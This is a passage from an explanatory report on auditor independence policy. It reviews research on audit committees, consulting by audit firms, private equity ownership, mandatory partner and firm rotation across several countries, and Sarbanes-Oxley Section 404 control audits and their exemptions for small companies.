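Romano also doubted that independent audit committees would help. *Quack Corporate Governance* (Romano 2005), a shorter version of her article, reports that none of the studies of company performance she reviewed found a link with the committee's independence. Their measures of performance included profits, share prices and the productivity of investment. But company performance is a rather indirect test of an audit committee, whose main job is to keep the accounts accurate. Another twelve studies looked at problems in the financial statements themselves. Romano judged from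 the research as a whole that requiring independent committees would bring investors little benefit.

Other research is more favorable to audit committees, and generally finds that companies with stronger committees have more extensive audits and more reliable accounts. But companies that choose strong committees may also be more careful in other ways, so a law that requires a careless company to have one may not have the same effect.

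Neither group of studies provides much evidence on the most important change in Section 301, which gave audit committees control over hiring the auditor and setting its fee. Stock exchanges had adopted rules on independent audit committees in 1999, so many companies already had independent directors on their committees, but those directors often lacked this control. A study that compares committees by membership, using data from years when managers still hired the auditor, can't show the effect of giving the committee that power.

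### The return of consulting

Under the 2002 law, audit firms could still rebuild their consulting businesses by serving companies they did not audit. By 2014, PCAOB board members were warning that the growth of non-audit services at the major firms might put auditors' independence at risk.

Consulting could also harm audits by distracting firms from them. *Shifting Fees and Increasing Restatements*, from Notre Dame Business, describes a study by Beardsley, Lassila and Omer of 561 audit offices from 2004 to 2013. When audit fees fell, offices put more effort into selling other services, and more of their clients later had to restate their accounts. The ban on selling certain services to a firm's own audit clients would do little to prevent this. Lower audit fees may also have led offices to do less auditing, so the study doesn't prove that consulting caused the errors.

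The growth of consulting can also make it hard to change auditors. Only four firms may be able to audit a large multinational company. If one is its current auditor and the other three sell it services that an auditor may not sell to a company it audits, it must end one of those contracts before it can switch. *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules* (Ho, 2026) reports that a company's chairman and an audit committee member complained about this lack of choice to Kurt Hohl, the SEC's chief accountant.

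### The 2026 review and private equity

Hohl is now reviewing the independence rules. In December 2025 he named artificial intelligence and outside investment in audit firms as new pressures on independence, in remarks published as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC’s Chief Accountant Speaks on SEC and PCAOB Developments*. The press later reported that the SEC planned to relax the rules. Hohl denied this in June 2026, saying "Nothing could be further from the truth." He said the review was meant to check that the rules are still clear and workable. But it was prompted partly by complaints about too little choice, and it could still end in looser limits on particular services.

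The review has three steps, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *Conversation with SEC Leaders* (2026), an account by the audit firms' own association:

1. SEC staff update their published answers to common questions. Hohl said that the last update was about six years ago. The SEC's *Application of the Commission's Rules on Auditor Independence, Frequently Asked Questions* (2019) states that these answers are staff views and not rules.
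2. The PCAOB brings its own independence standards into line with the SEC's. It adopted them from the accounting profession as a temporary measure more than two decades ago. Hohl went further in May, saying that the PCAOB doesn't need its own rules, as Bloomberg Law's *Auditor Ethics Guidance Ready for a Refresh, SEC Official Says* (2026) reported.
3. The SEC may then revise its own rules. Hohl said that a proposal would come in 2027 at the earliest.

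Private equity funds, which buy companies in order to sell them later at a profit, have been investing in accounting firms. In June 2026 the investment company KKR bought a stake in Crowe, a large American firm, in a deal reportedly valued at nearly $3 billion (Bramwell 2026, *Crowe Locks Up Private Equity Capital From KKR*). American deals usually leave the audit practice in the hands of its accountants, while the investors buy into the tax and consulting business that works alongside it. The money can pay for new technology. But a fund may also own companies that the firm audits, and it has reason to want cheaper audits and more consulting sales. Congress wrote the 2002 rules when partners typically owned their firms, and those rules focus on what an auditor sells to its client.

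Senator Elizabeth Warren urged the PCAOB in May to write standards that protect auditors' independence under private equity ownership, according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026). Cohn's *AICPA weighs PE and tech impact on audit independence* (2026) reports that the American Institute of CPAs, the accountants' professional body, is considering the same issue for its own rules. In Britain, the private equity firm Cinven holds 60 percent of Grant Thornton's UK business. Malcolm Gomersall, who heads that business, argues that the new structure will improve audits because it brings more scrutiny, according to The Irish Times' *Grant Thornton's UK boss defends private equity ownership* (2026). Gomersall has an interest in the deal, and it is too recent to test his claim fairly by looking at restatements.

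## Limiting how long a partner or firm may stay

Even an auditor that sells a company only the audit has a reason to please the company's managers, because losing the client means losing future audit fees. Suppose a firm earns $5 million a year from a client and expects to keep it for another 20 years. A dispute over the accounts then puts $100 million of future fees at risk, but only $10 million if the law requires the firm to leave in two years.

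A long stay can also weaken an auditor's judgment. A partner who accepted an accounting method five years ago is unlikely to challenge it now, since that would mean admitting a mistake. A newcomer has no past approvals to defend but knows less about the business, and may miss an odd entry that an experienced auditor would spot.

Lawmakers can limit how long an individual partner or a whole firm may audit a company. When only the partner changes, someone new judges the accounts and the firm keeps its files and most of its team, but it still wants to keep the client. Changing the firm also removes the incentive to keep the client, but loses nearly everything the old team had learned. In 2002 Congress required companies' auditors to rotate partners and ordered a study of rotating firms.

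### Changing the partner

Section 203 of Sarbanes-Oxley bars the lead partner, who runs the audit, and the reviewing partner, who checks the lead partner's work, from serving the same client for more than five consecutive years. The law set no minimum time away, but the SEC's 2003 rules require five years, which prevents a partner from handing the client to a colleague for a year and then returning. Other partners with a substantial role may serve seven years and must then stay away for two. The SEC exempted firms with fewer than five public audit clients and fewer than ten partners, provided that the PCAOB reviews their work at least every three years.

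SEC staff apply the limit in light of its purpose, which is to give the accounts a "fresh look". If a partner takes on a new client and audits several years of its accounts in one engagement, the staff count that work as only one year toward the limit, because the partner had no earlier relationship with the company (staff answer reproduced in PwC, 2003).

American audit firms did not have to name their partners publicly until 2017, so outsiders had trouble telling when a partner changed. Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2021), in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, used confidential PCAOB data to identify these changes. Their sample covered 3,300 clients of the six largest audit firms and 2,385 mandatory partner changes from 2008 to 2014, according to CPA Practice Advisor. They found no evidence that audits got worse the longer a partner stayed, and little sign that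 a new partner's fresh look improved them. After a change, the audit team worked more hours but the client paid lower fees, and both effects reversed later in the partner's term. The audit firm therefore seems to bear the initial cost of the new partner's learning.

Gipper and colleagues also found evidence of "shadowing", in which firms prepare for the handover before the lead partner leaves. This probably explains part of the result. When a successor has already spent time on the audit, less knowledge is lost in the handover, but the successor's view is also less independent.

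The study compares partners at different points in a five-year term, so it can't show how a partner would perform in year twelve. If partners' judgment declines only after ten years, the rule prevents the harm, and data from companies under the rule will show no decline. A smaller American study by Li, Sherwood and colleagues, also described in CPA Practice Advisor, looked at 171 mandatory partner changes and likewise found no material improvement from bringing in a new partner.

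Laurion, Lawrence and Ryans (2017), in *U.S. Audit Partner Rotations*, compared companies that changed audit partners with companies that did not. They identified partners from public letters between companies and the SEC, which sometimes list the partner among the recipients. Misstatements were about as frequent after a change as before, but companies discovered and announced more restatements. Companies with new partners also increased their valuation allowances for deferred tax, which reduce the recorded value of future tax savings when a company may not earn enough profit to use them. The larger allowances suggest that new partners were less willing to accept managers' optimism.

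Discoveries can rise while misstatements stay the same because researchers assign a misstatement to the year whose accounts were wrong and a discovery to the year when someone found the error. Suppose a company overstated its profits in 2008 and 2009, and a new partner found the error in 2010. The misstatements fall in the old partner's years and the discovery in the new partner's. The new partner may make as many mistakes as the old one, through unfamiliarity with the business, and still uncover errors the old partner missed or tolerated.

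These discoveries give investors correct figures sooner, even if new partners prevent no errors. But they also make the count of misstatements harder to interpret. The old partner's errors are more likely to come out, while the new partner's may stay hidden until the next change. That should make the years after a change look better than they were. Laurion and colleagues still found no improvement, which is some evidence against the idea that a new partner prevents errors.

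Data from China allow a more direct test. Auditors can insist that a company correct errors in its draft accounts before publication. Records of these corrections, called audit adjustments, usually stay in the auditor's files, but Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) obtained Chinese records for *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?* They found that adjustments were more frequent in the departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. The rise in the last year is consistent with partners taking more care when a successor is about to read their files. A study that looks only for improvement after the handover would miss this benefit, and could even make the new partner look worse by comparison.

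The Chinese result is fairly good evidence that rotation can improve an audit. The extra adjustments could also mean that the drafts had become worse, but that is unlikely because partners must leave on a fixed schedule, whatever the state of the accounts. In the United States, the clearest gain is that companies find more old errors, and the drawbacks appear small.

### The failed push to rotate firms

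American reformers have proposed limits on audit firms' tenure since the 1970s. That decade, the Cohen Commission, which reviewed auditors' responsibilities, decided to leave the choice to audit committees. Witnesses disagreed about limits again in the hearings before Sarbanes-Oxley, and Congress told its investigative agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), to study them.

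GAO's *Public Accounting Firms* (2003) relied largely on surveys. The agency heard from 74 of the 97 audit firms with at least ten public clients, and from 201 finance chiefs and 191 audit committee chairs at a sample of the 1,000 largest American companies. These companies had kept the same auditor for about 22 years on average. Nearly all respondents thought the costs of mandatory rotation would probably exceed the benefits, and about 79 percent of the audit firms and companies thought changing firms raised the risk of a failed audit in the new auditor's early years.

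About 59 percent of the audit firms in the survey also said they would probably move their most knowledgeable staff to other clients near the end of their term with a client. They acknowledged that this would make an audit failure more likely. The hope of keeping a client can bias an auditor, but it also gives the firm a reason to assign good people to the work.

In an illustration based on these answers, GAO estimated that the extra first-year costs for the new auditor's learning, marketing, selection and support could come to between 43 and 128 percent of the usual annual audit fee. Audit fees averaged about 0.04 percent of operating expenses at the large companies GAO checked and 0.08 percent at the small ones, so even the highest estimate amounts to about 0.05 percent of a large company's expenses for one year, or 0.1 percent of a small company's. With a ten-year limit, a company would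 pay this once a decade. Rotation would therefore pay for itself even if it prevented fairly little fraud, provided that it did not make audits worse.

The respondents also had an interest in the answer, because audit firms did not want to lose clients and finance chiefs did not want to train new auditors. But GAO interviewed investors, regulators and consumer advocates too, and most of them agreed with the survey respondents. The agency concluded that the benefits were harder to predict than the costs, and advised regulators to wait several years to see how the other reforms worked.

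In August 2011 the PCAOB (2011) reopened the question with a concept release, which invites comment before the board proposes any rule. Its chairman, James Doty, said that any serious discussion of independence had to consider "the fundamental conflict of the audit client paying the auditor". In *Issuance of a Concept Release on Auditor Independence and Audit Firm Rotation*, Doty (2011) presented rotation as a counterweight to that conflict. The board asked whether a limit should apply only to terms of more than ten years, or only to audits of the largest companies.

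PCAOB board member Dan Goelzer questioned whether mandatory audit firm rotation was practical or worth its cost, according to Cooley's *PCAOB Votes to Issue Concept Release Regarding Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation*. He added that a correlation between long tenure and deficient audits would not prove that tenure caused the deficiencies. Large, complicated companies may keep their auditors longer and also be harder to audit.

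More than 600 comments arrived, and 96 percent of them opposed mandatory rotation, according to the House Committee on Financial Services' *Audit Integrity and Job Protection Act* (2013). *Audit Firm Perspective on Audit Firm Rotation and Enhancing Independence* examined the letters of 15 audit firms and found that they gave much the same reasons. The objections from firms, companies and investors included these:

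- **Lost knowledge.** KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, wrote that some evidence showed fraud to be more likely in an auditor's early years with a client, as Jim Hamilton's blog (2012) reported.
- **Too few firms.** Disney said that excluding one of the four largest firms might force a global company to pick a worse auditor. Procter & Gamble used one of the four as its auditor and the other three as consultants. It would have to choose its next auditor one or two changes ahead, so that the firm could give up its consulting work in time, and would lose its power to bargain over the fee.
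- **Weaker audit committees.** The National Association of Corporate Directors argued that a forced change would undermine the committee's authority to choose the best auditor, which Sarbanes-Oxley had only recently given it.
- **Cost.** Companies that had changed auditors in the previous ten years told the Business Roundtable, a group of chief executives, that the change had cost them from $500,000 to more than $5 million.

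The number of letters is weak evidence of whether rotation works, since most audit firms and companies would have opposed it either way. BlackRock's letter deserves more attention because BlackRock invests on other people's behalf, and rotation is meant to protect investors. It opposed the rule, writing that it knew of no empirical evidence that rotation would make auditors more independent or skeptical.

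KPMG's point about early years is weaker than it looks. Before any mandatory rule, companies changed auditors by choice, and some did so because the old auditor had objected to their accounts. Fraud may therefore be common after such changes even if new auditors are just as good at finding it. But if new auditors do miss more while they learn about a client, a short limit would make this problem much more common. For example, if an auditor's first two years with a client are weak, changing firms every ten years would put a fifth of all audits in those weak years at any time, compared with a twentieth if companies changed every 40 years.

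More recent figures are hard to interpret for the same reason. PCAOB's *Data Points* reports that 29 percent of the companies that withdrew and reissued their accounts between 2005 and 2024 had changed auditors in the year before, while 11 percent of all companies changed auditors in a typical year. *Changing Auditors?* (2025) reports that about 3 percent of companies reissued accounts each year. Together these figures imply that roughly 8 percent of companies with a new auditor reissued their accounts, compared with 2 to 3 percent of the others. A new auditor may well uncover old errors, but these companies were free to keep their auditors, and a company with troubled accounts is more likely to lose or dismiss one. The gap is therefore probably larger than the gain from a mandatory change would be.

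A bill from Representatives Robert Hurt, a Republican, and Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, would have barred the PCAOB from requiring companies to change audit firms and directed GAO to update its 2003 study. The House committee approved it by 52 votes to 0 in June 2013. Hurt brought it to the floor on July 8 under an expedited procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, according to the Congressional Record's *Audit Integrity and Job Protection Act* (2013). The House passed it by 321 votes to 62 (Journal of Accountancy, 2013). The bill went no further, and ProPublica's *H.R.1564* lists no major action after July 9.

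The PCAOB dropped the idea of a term limit anyway. At a budget meeting with the SEC on February 5, 2014, Doty said the board had no "active project or work going on" toward one, according to NYSSCPA's *PCAOB chair says board won't push on audit rotation*. WilmerHale's *PCAOB Ends Mandatory Rotation Project* notes that companies, audit committees and accounting firms had all strongly opposed the idea.

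The board adopted disclosure instead. Its 2017 standard for audit reports, AS 3101, requires the auditor to state the year in which it began serving the company without a break. This took effect for financial years ending on or after December 15, 2017, and is easy to meet because the firm normally knows the date. Investors who worry about a long relationship can raise it with the directors or vote against the auditor at companies that hold such a vote. But investors can't judge an audit's quality from the date alone, and research has not established a length of tenure at which they should start to worry.

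### Europe's ten-year limit

In early 2014, the year Doty dropped the project, European Union member states approved a requirement for listed companies, banks and insurers to change audit firms every ten years, with longer periods in some cases, as Journal of Accountancy's *Auditing* (2014) reported. The rules, in Regulation 537/2014, have applied since June 17, 2016.

A member state may let a company keep its auditor for up to 20 years if the company holds a public tender after the first ten, or up to 24 years if it appoints two or more firms at that point to audit the accounts jointly. Member states may also set a limit shorter than ten years. A firm that reaches the limit cannot audit the company again for the next four years. A company that holds a tender can reappoint the same auditor, so in countries that allow this extension the ten-year limit works more like a duty to consider other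 firms' bids.

The regulation also restricts what auditors may sell, and goes further than American law:

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Lead partner | Five years, then five away | Seven years, then three away |
| Audit firm | No limit | Ten years, then four away, with possible extensions |
| Tax services from the auditor | Mostly allowed, if the audit committee approves | Mostly banned, though member states may allow some |
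| Fees for permitted non-audit services | No cap | 70 percent of the average audit fee over the previous three years |

The European list of banned services also covers payroll and advice linked to the client's financing or investment strategy. Under the fee cap, a company that paid its auditor an average of €2 million a year for audits over three years may buy up to €1.4 million of permitted services from it in the fourth. Services the law requires do not count toward the cap.

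The limits on tenure and on services make each other harder to apply. A consulting firm that wants to bid for an audit must first end its banned work, and it must end work on internal controls and financial systems a full financial year ahead. Procter & Gamble described this difficulty.

Rotation's effect on market concentration is also uncertain. Rotation makes firms compete for contracts that one firm might otherwise have kept for decades. But it does not create new firms that can audit a multinational, and a smaller firm that wins a large client knows it must eventually give that client up. In the GAO survey, 83 percent of the audit firms expected rotation to make the American market more concentrated or leave it unchanged. The four largest firms already audited companies that accounted for 99 percent of public companies' sales.

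### What happened where firms had to leave

Italy has the longest experience with mandatory rotation, having required listed companies to change audit firms since 1975. For many years the limit was three terms of three years each. Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015), in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?*, studied audit fees and hours around these changes. Departing auditors charged about 7 percent more than normal in their last year, although they did no extra work. New auditors worked about 17 percent more hours than normal in their first year but charged about 16 percent less. Judged by accruals, the quality of reported profits was lower in the first three years after a change than later in the auditor's stay.

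The result for the last year conflicts with what the American firms told GAO, since the Italian auditors did not cut their effort as the end of their term approached. *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* (Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta, 2016) found that Italian auditors were most conservative in the last three of their nine years. Auditors with little future income to protect may find it easier to stand up to managers, as the example of the $5 million client suggests. They may also know the company best by then. Shorter terms would help if independence explains the result, but would do harm if knowledge does.

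Spain set a nine-year limit in 1988 and repealed it in 1995, before it had forced any auditor out. In *Does Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation Enhance Auditor Independence?*, Ruiz-Barbadillo, Gómez-Aguilar and Carrera (2009) examined financially troubled companies while the limit was law and after its repeal. They found no evidence that auditors were more willing to issue going-concern warnings under the limit. This is a fair test of whether a fixed end date makes auditors bolder, but not of whether a new auditor brings a fresh look, because no company had to change auditors. Auditors who doubted that the limit would survive also had little reason to act as if they would have to leave.

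From 2006 to 2010, South Korea required companies to change audit firms every six years. *The Effect of Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation on Audit Quality and Audit Fees* (Kwon, Lim and Simnett, 2014) examines both audit fees and audit hours, which Korean companies disclose. Audit quality, measured by discretionary accruals, was no better or worse after a forced change than under long-serving auditors before the rule or after a voluntary change. Companies forced to change paid higher fees than before 2006, but lower fees than companies that kept their auditors in the same years. Fees and hours also rose at companies that had not been forced to change, so something other than rotation must explain part of the increase.

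In 2018 Korea adopted a stronger remedy. A company that has chosen its own auditor for six years must accept one that the financial regulator designates for the next three. Under ordinary rotation, managers still influence the choice of the next auditor, and firms compete to win the work. A designated auditor doesn't need the company to choose it, so it has less reason to please the company, at least until it hopes to win the client back.

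The European reform of 2016 is harder to judge than the Korean rule because the limit on tenure, the longer list of banned services and the fee cap took effect together, as the provisions of Sarbanes-Oxley did. The transition dates help to isolate the effect of the tenure limit. Companies whose auditor had served at least 20 years in June 2014 could not renew the contract after June 2020, while those whose auditor had served 11 to 19 years had until June 2023. Researchers can therefore compare companies just above and just below the 20-year line between June 2020 and June 2023. Companies that switched early to avoid the rush weaken the comparison because they chose when to switch.

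### Whether the results carry over

Audit firms in Italy, China and Korea face different courts, regulators and competitors from those in the United States, so a rule that helps in one country may not help in another. Some of the best evidence comes from comparing provinces within China. Bandyopadhyay, Chen and Yu (2014), in *Mandatory audit partner rotation, audit market concentration, and audit quality*, studied 273 listed companies there between 2004 and 2011. Audit quality improved in the three years after a mandatory change of partner. The gain was largest in provinces with weak legal development and many competing auditors, and rotation did not improve audits where legal conventions were more developed.

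This pattern suggests that rotation partly substitutes for other checks, since auditors who already fear lawsuits and inspections need less scrutiny from a successor. American auditors face investor lawsuits and PCAOB inspections, which may be why Gipper and colleagues found so little benefit from rotation there. But Chinese provinces also differ in wealth and in the kinds of companies they contain, and a sample of 273 companies leaves few for each combination of law and competition. Research described by CUHK Business School also raises doubts about whether rotation works in China when the incoming and outgoing auditors have close personal ties.

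Some of the apparent gap between China and the United States may come from better Chinese data rather than weaker Chinese courts. In China, Lennox and colleagues could see the corrections that auditors demanded, while American researchers had to rely on later signs, such as restatements.

Findings about the costs of rotation seem to apply across countries better than findings about its benefits. Audit teams worked more hours after a change of partner in the United States and after a change of firm in Italy, as one would expect wherever newcomers have to learn a client's business. The benefits depend on the other checks on auditors, so a regulator with few inspectors and weak courts has more reason to try rotation than the PCAOB had in 2011. It could start by rotating partners, since the gains in China came from changing the partner, and no study of Italy, Spain or Korea described here shows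 a comparable gain from mandatory firm rotation.

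## Requiring an audit of internal controls, and exempting small companies

Bans on consulting and limits on tenure are meant to make auditors more willing to object to bad accounts. Section 404 of Sarbanes-Oxley requires auditors to examine the procedures a company uses to produce its accounts, as well as the accounts themselves. Sound procedures should reduce errors, and an auditor who finds a faulty procedure can warn investors before it leads to a wrong figure.

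The cost of this work made Section 404 one of the most criticized parts of the law, and Congress and the SEC have since exempted more and more companies from the audit requirement.

### How a control audit works

A company that makes machines should record a sale only once the machine has left the warehouse, but a sales team short of its quarterly target has a reason to record sales early. The company might use two internal controls to guard against this. Its software could block an invoice until the warehouse enters a shipment, and a finance manager could review every override.

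Section 404(a) makes managers responsible for assessing such controls. In practice, they do the following every year:

1. Identify the accounts in which a material error could arise, and how it could happen.
2. Find the controls that should prevent or catch each such error.
3. Test those controls, for example by picking a sample of invoices and looking for the matching shipping records.
4. Judge how serious any flaws are.
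5. State in the annual report whether the controls were effective at the end of the year.

A company with even one material weakness must report that its controls are ineffective, whether or not the weakness has caused an error. For example, a machine maker may have a material weakness if nobody reviews overrides of its controls, even if every sale it recorded was genuine. Because the assessment describes the controls at year-end, a company that repairs a weakness before then can still report effective controls.

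Under Section 404(b), the auditor tests the controls too and publishes its own opinion on them. The same firm audits the accounts at the same time, so it can use the results of each audit in the other. If the shipping block works, the auditor can check fewer individual sales. The opinions on the controls and the accounts can differ, since a company with weak controls may still correct its errors before it publishes its accounts.

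An exempt company's managers must still report on its internal controls. Its auditor must still learn how the controls work and judge whether the relevant ones are well designed and in use, according to the SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), a proposal to widen the exemption. If the auditor comes across a material weakness, it must report the weakness in writing to managers and the audit committee. But the auditor need not test every important control, and it gives investors no opinion on the controls. Studies of the exemption therefore measure the value that the extra testing and published opinion add to an ordinary audit.

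### From Standard 2 to Standard 5

The PCAOB's first rules for this work, Auditing Standard No. 2, applied from late 2004 to companies with a public float of at least $75 million. They required the auditor to give two opinions, one on the controls and one on how well management had assessed them. The auditor had to follow at least one example of every major type of transaction through the company's systems from start to finish. It also had to gather fresh evidence every year, even on controls that had not changed, and the rules tightly limited how far it could rely on tests by the company's own staff.

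Compliance cost far more than regulators had expected. In 2003 the SEC estimated that the rules would cost the average company about $91,000 a year, excluding the auditor's fee. Financial Executives International, an association of finance chiefs, later surveyed 217 companies with average revenue of $5 billion and found an average first-year cost of $4.36 million, including the auditor's fee.

In 2007 the PCAOB replaced these rules with Auditing Standard No. 5, which still applies under the name AS 2201. The auditor now starts with the accounts as a whole and with company-wide controls, such as the audit committee's oversight, and then works down only to the controls that guard against a material error. At the machine maker, the auditor would concentrate on the shipping block and spend little time on approvals for office supplies. The new standard also dropped the separate opinion on management's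 assessment and let auditors use work from earlier years and rely more on tests by the company's staff.

The average yearly cost of Section 404 at companies with audited controls fell from $2.87 million before the 2007 changes to $2.33 million after them, according to an SEC survey. The SEC (2026) also cites a 2011 study by its staff that found a statistically significant decrease in compliance costs, including audit fees, after the new standard and the SEC's accompanying guidance for managers. Part of the decline probably came from experience, because a company has to document its controls from scratch only once.

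### What covered companies gained

For companies with audited controls, it is hard to tell from the final reports what the auditor contributed. In recent years, the SEC found only two cases in which management and the auditor published different conclusions about a company's controls. They could agree because the auditor merely repeated management's view, or because the auditor found the weaknesses and told managers, who then had little choice but to report them.

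Audit firms' own records from the first years of the rule favor the second explanation. Bedard and Graham (2011) analyzed them in *Detection and Severity Classifications of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Internal Control Deficiencies* and found that auditors, rather than the companies, had detected about three-quarters of the flaws that remained unrepaired, mostly by testing controls. Companies also tended to rate the flaws as less serious than their auditors did. The auditors' testing therefore appears to have uncovered many flaws that managers had missed or played down, at least when Standard 2 required so much testing.

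Investors seem to value sound controls. In *The Effect of SOX Internal Control Deficiencies on Firm Risk and Cost of Equity*, Ashbaugh-Skaife, Collins and colleagues (2009) studied companies that had disclosed control flaws and later received a clean opinion on their controls. Around the time of the clean opinion, these companies' cost of equity, the yearly return that shareholders demand, fell by an average of 1.51 percentage points. If a company earns $10 million a year for its shareholders indefinitely, a fall from 10 percent to 8.49 percent raises its value from $100 million to about $118 million.

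The fall reflects how investors viewed companies that had repaired their controls and had an auditor confirm it. A company that replaces a weak finance department may also improve in other ways, so the repair may not explain the whole fall. The figure also does not apply to the many companies whose controls were sound all along, which paid for an audit that found no weaknesses.

The people who run companies were less enthusiastic. *Economic Effects of SOX Section 404 Compliance* (Alexander, Bauguess and colleagues, 2013) analyzed answers from 2,901 corporate insiders to an SEC survey of 2008 and 2009. Most saw some benefit, but on average they did not think the benefits outweighed the costs, especially at smaller companies. Their opinion improved with each year of experience and after the 2007 changes. The SEC's proposal describes the paper as finding that benefits exceeded costs, but a footnote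 in the proposal cites a 2009 SEC study, based on a survey of executives, that found the opposite. Insiders know the costs well, but much of the benefit goes to investors and lenders, so the survey probably understates the total benefit.

### Warnings that come too late

If control audits work as intended, an auditor should report a weakness before the accounts go wrong, or at least before the company has to correct them. Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, tested this on companies that later restated their accounts because of errors they traced to weak controls. Only about a third of these companies had disclosed the weaknesses during the period when their accounts were wrong, and the share fell over the years studied. The rest had reported effective controls, and if they revised that conclusion at all, they did so after the error was known.

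Rice and Weber also found that companies were less likely to disclose their weaknesses in time if they needed outside financing, paid their auditors more for non-audit services or used a large audit firm. Companies that had recently changed their auditor or management were more likely to do so. The result for non-audit services fits the worry that these fees make auditors more lenient, though studies of going-concern warnings did not confirm it.

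Auditors still often fail to give early warning of weak controls. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) describes a 2023 study of companies whose accounts later proved unreliable. Auditors had given 34 percent of these companies an adverse opinion on their controls during the misstated period or the year before. They had given the other 66 percent a favorable opinion, which they revised only after the problem became public. In another study that GAO reviewed, auditors had reported material weaknesses before 36 of 127 frauds, or 28 percent.

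These figures make control audits look worse than they are, because the samples are drawn from companies that restated their accounts. If an auditor finds a weakness early and the company fixes it, no restatement follows and the company never enters the sample. Even so, a clean opinion on controls is much weaker reassurance than it sounds, because most of the companies in these samples had one when their accounts were wrong.

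Part of the explanation may be that companies are penalized for disclosing weaknesses. *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (Rice, Weber and Wu, 2015) found that, after a restatement, lawsuits and the departure of managers and auditors were more common at companies that had disclosed their weaknesses beforehand than at companies that had not. Investors' lawyers can use an earlier disclosure as evidence that managers knew of the problem, so a manager who expects this has a reason to call a weakness minor.

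### The $75 million line

Companies with a public float below $75 million never had to comply with Section 404(b), because the SEC kept postponing their deadline until Dodd-Frank permanently exempted them in July 2010. Researchers can use the $75 million threshold as a natural experiment.

*The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) compared companies above and below the size cutoff for compliance when the rule first took effect. Companies that had to comply paid much higher audit fees and reported more conservative profits, a sign that managers were inflating them less. Compliance also reduced the market value of small companies, so judged by share prices, its costs were greater than its benefits.

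The comparison is a good one, but it measures the effect of both halves of Section 404 together, because companies below the threshold did not have to produce management's own report until the end of 2007. Auditors were also working under Standard 2, the most expensive version of the rule. Iliev's result shows that this version was not worth its cost for companies of about $75 million, which is weaker evidence against the cheaper version that followed.

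Zhang (2007), in *Economic Consequences of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, used the postponements instead. As the SEC explains, the length of a company's extension depended on the month in which its financial year ended. Among the small companies, with a median market value of $22 million, those with the longer delay gained 1.3 percent in value relative to the others, or about $286,000 for the median company. Among the larger companies, with a median value of $509 million, the difference was not significant. The audit therefore seems to be much less of a burden for a company worth several hundred million dollars than for a very small one.

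A fixed threshold also gives companies a reason to stay below it. Suppose outsiders hold 10 million of a company's shares, priced at $8 each, so its float is $80 million. If the company spends $8 million buying back a million of those shares and the price stays the same, its float falls to $72 million and it avoids the audit requirement, but it can no longer invest that money in the business.

In *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009) found that the exemption, which was meant to help small companies grow, gave some of them a reason to stay small. Companies near the threshold invested less, paid more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders, compared with similar companies that had no threshold to avoid. They also announced more bad news and reported lower profits, both of which can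 hold down the share price.

Dharmapala (2016) studied the same behavior in *Estimating the Compliance Costs of Securities Regulation*. He looked for bunching, a surplus of companies just below a threshold and a shortage just above it. The size of the surplus indicates how much companies will give up to avoid the rule. For example, if a smooth curve drawn through the rest of the market predicts 100 companies with floats between $70 million and $75 million, but 115 appear there, about 15 have probably kept their floats down to avoid the rule. He found that companies do cluster below the $75 million line. The cost to them is harder to estimate, because cash paid out to shareholders is not lost, and the true cost is whatever the company would have earned by keeping it.

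Bunching can also distort comparisons between companies above and below the threshold, because those that worked to stay below it may have the highest compliance costs or the most to hide. Iliev addressed this by grouping companies by their float in 2002, before they knew that float would determine who had to comply.

### Fees saved and earnings lost

In *Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption*, Ge, Koester and McVay (2017) tried to measure the exemption's gains and losses in dollars. Their figures cover exempt companies from 2007 to 2014, a period mostly under Standard 5.

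The exemption benefited small companies by lowering their audit fees. Ge and colleagues compared small companies that were subject to the audit requirement with those that were exempt, and estimated that the requirement added an average of $73,165 a year to a company's audit fees. They estimated the total savings from the exemption at $388 million, equal to the added fees for about 5,300 yearly audits.

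The loss comes from companies that reported effective controls when their controls were weak. Nobody can observe these companies directly, so Ge and colleagues inferred how many there were. A company that does not admit a weakness is slower to repair it and may keep making decisions based on bad figures. For example, a manufacturer with unreliable stock records will order parts it already has. Ge and colleagues estimated that unrepaired weaknesses reduced these companies' later earnings by $719 million, and that a $935 million fall in their market value was delayed because investors were unaware of the weaknesses.

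| Estimate, 2007 to 2014 | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Audit fees saved | $388 million | Cash that exempt companies kept |
| Weaker performance | $719 million | Earnings lost because weaknesses went unrepaired |
| Delayed fall in market value | $935 million | Overpricing of shares until the weakness came to light |

Adding the last two figures, to get a cost of $1,654 million against savings of $388 million, would overstate what the exemption cost society. First, a delayed fall in price mostly moves money between investors. If a share worth $8 trades at $10 until a weakness becomes known, someone who buys it at $10 loses $2 and the seller gains $2. Society loses only to the extent that the wrong price sends capital to the wrong company. Second, the two figures overlap, because a share price falls partly in expectation of lower earnings.

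Comparing the estimated $719 million loss with the $388 million saving is more reasonable but still uncertain. The saving covers only audit fees, not the time staff would have spent with the auditors. If that time was worth as much as the fees, the exemption saved $776 million, slightly more than the estimated loss. The exemption is also responsible for the whole loss only if auditors would have exposed every hidden weakness. If they had exposed a third of them, the share of weaknesses disclosed in time in Rice and Weber's sample, audits would have prevented a loss of only about $240 million.

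The study shows that the audit fee a company saves is a poor measure of an exemption's value, because weak controls can cost the company more than the audit that would have found them. The study doesn't establish that the exemption did more harm than good.

### The exemption of 2020

Congress widened the exemption in 2012 to cover most newly public companies, known as emerging growth companies, for up to five years. The revenue limit is now $1.235 billion a year. In 2020 the SEC also exempted companies with annual revenue below $100 million and a float below $700 million. Many of these are biotechnology companies that spend years developing a drug before they have anything to sell.

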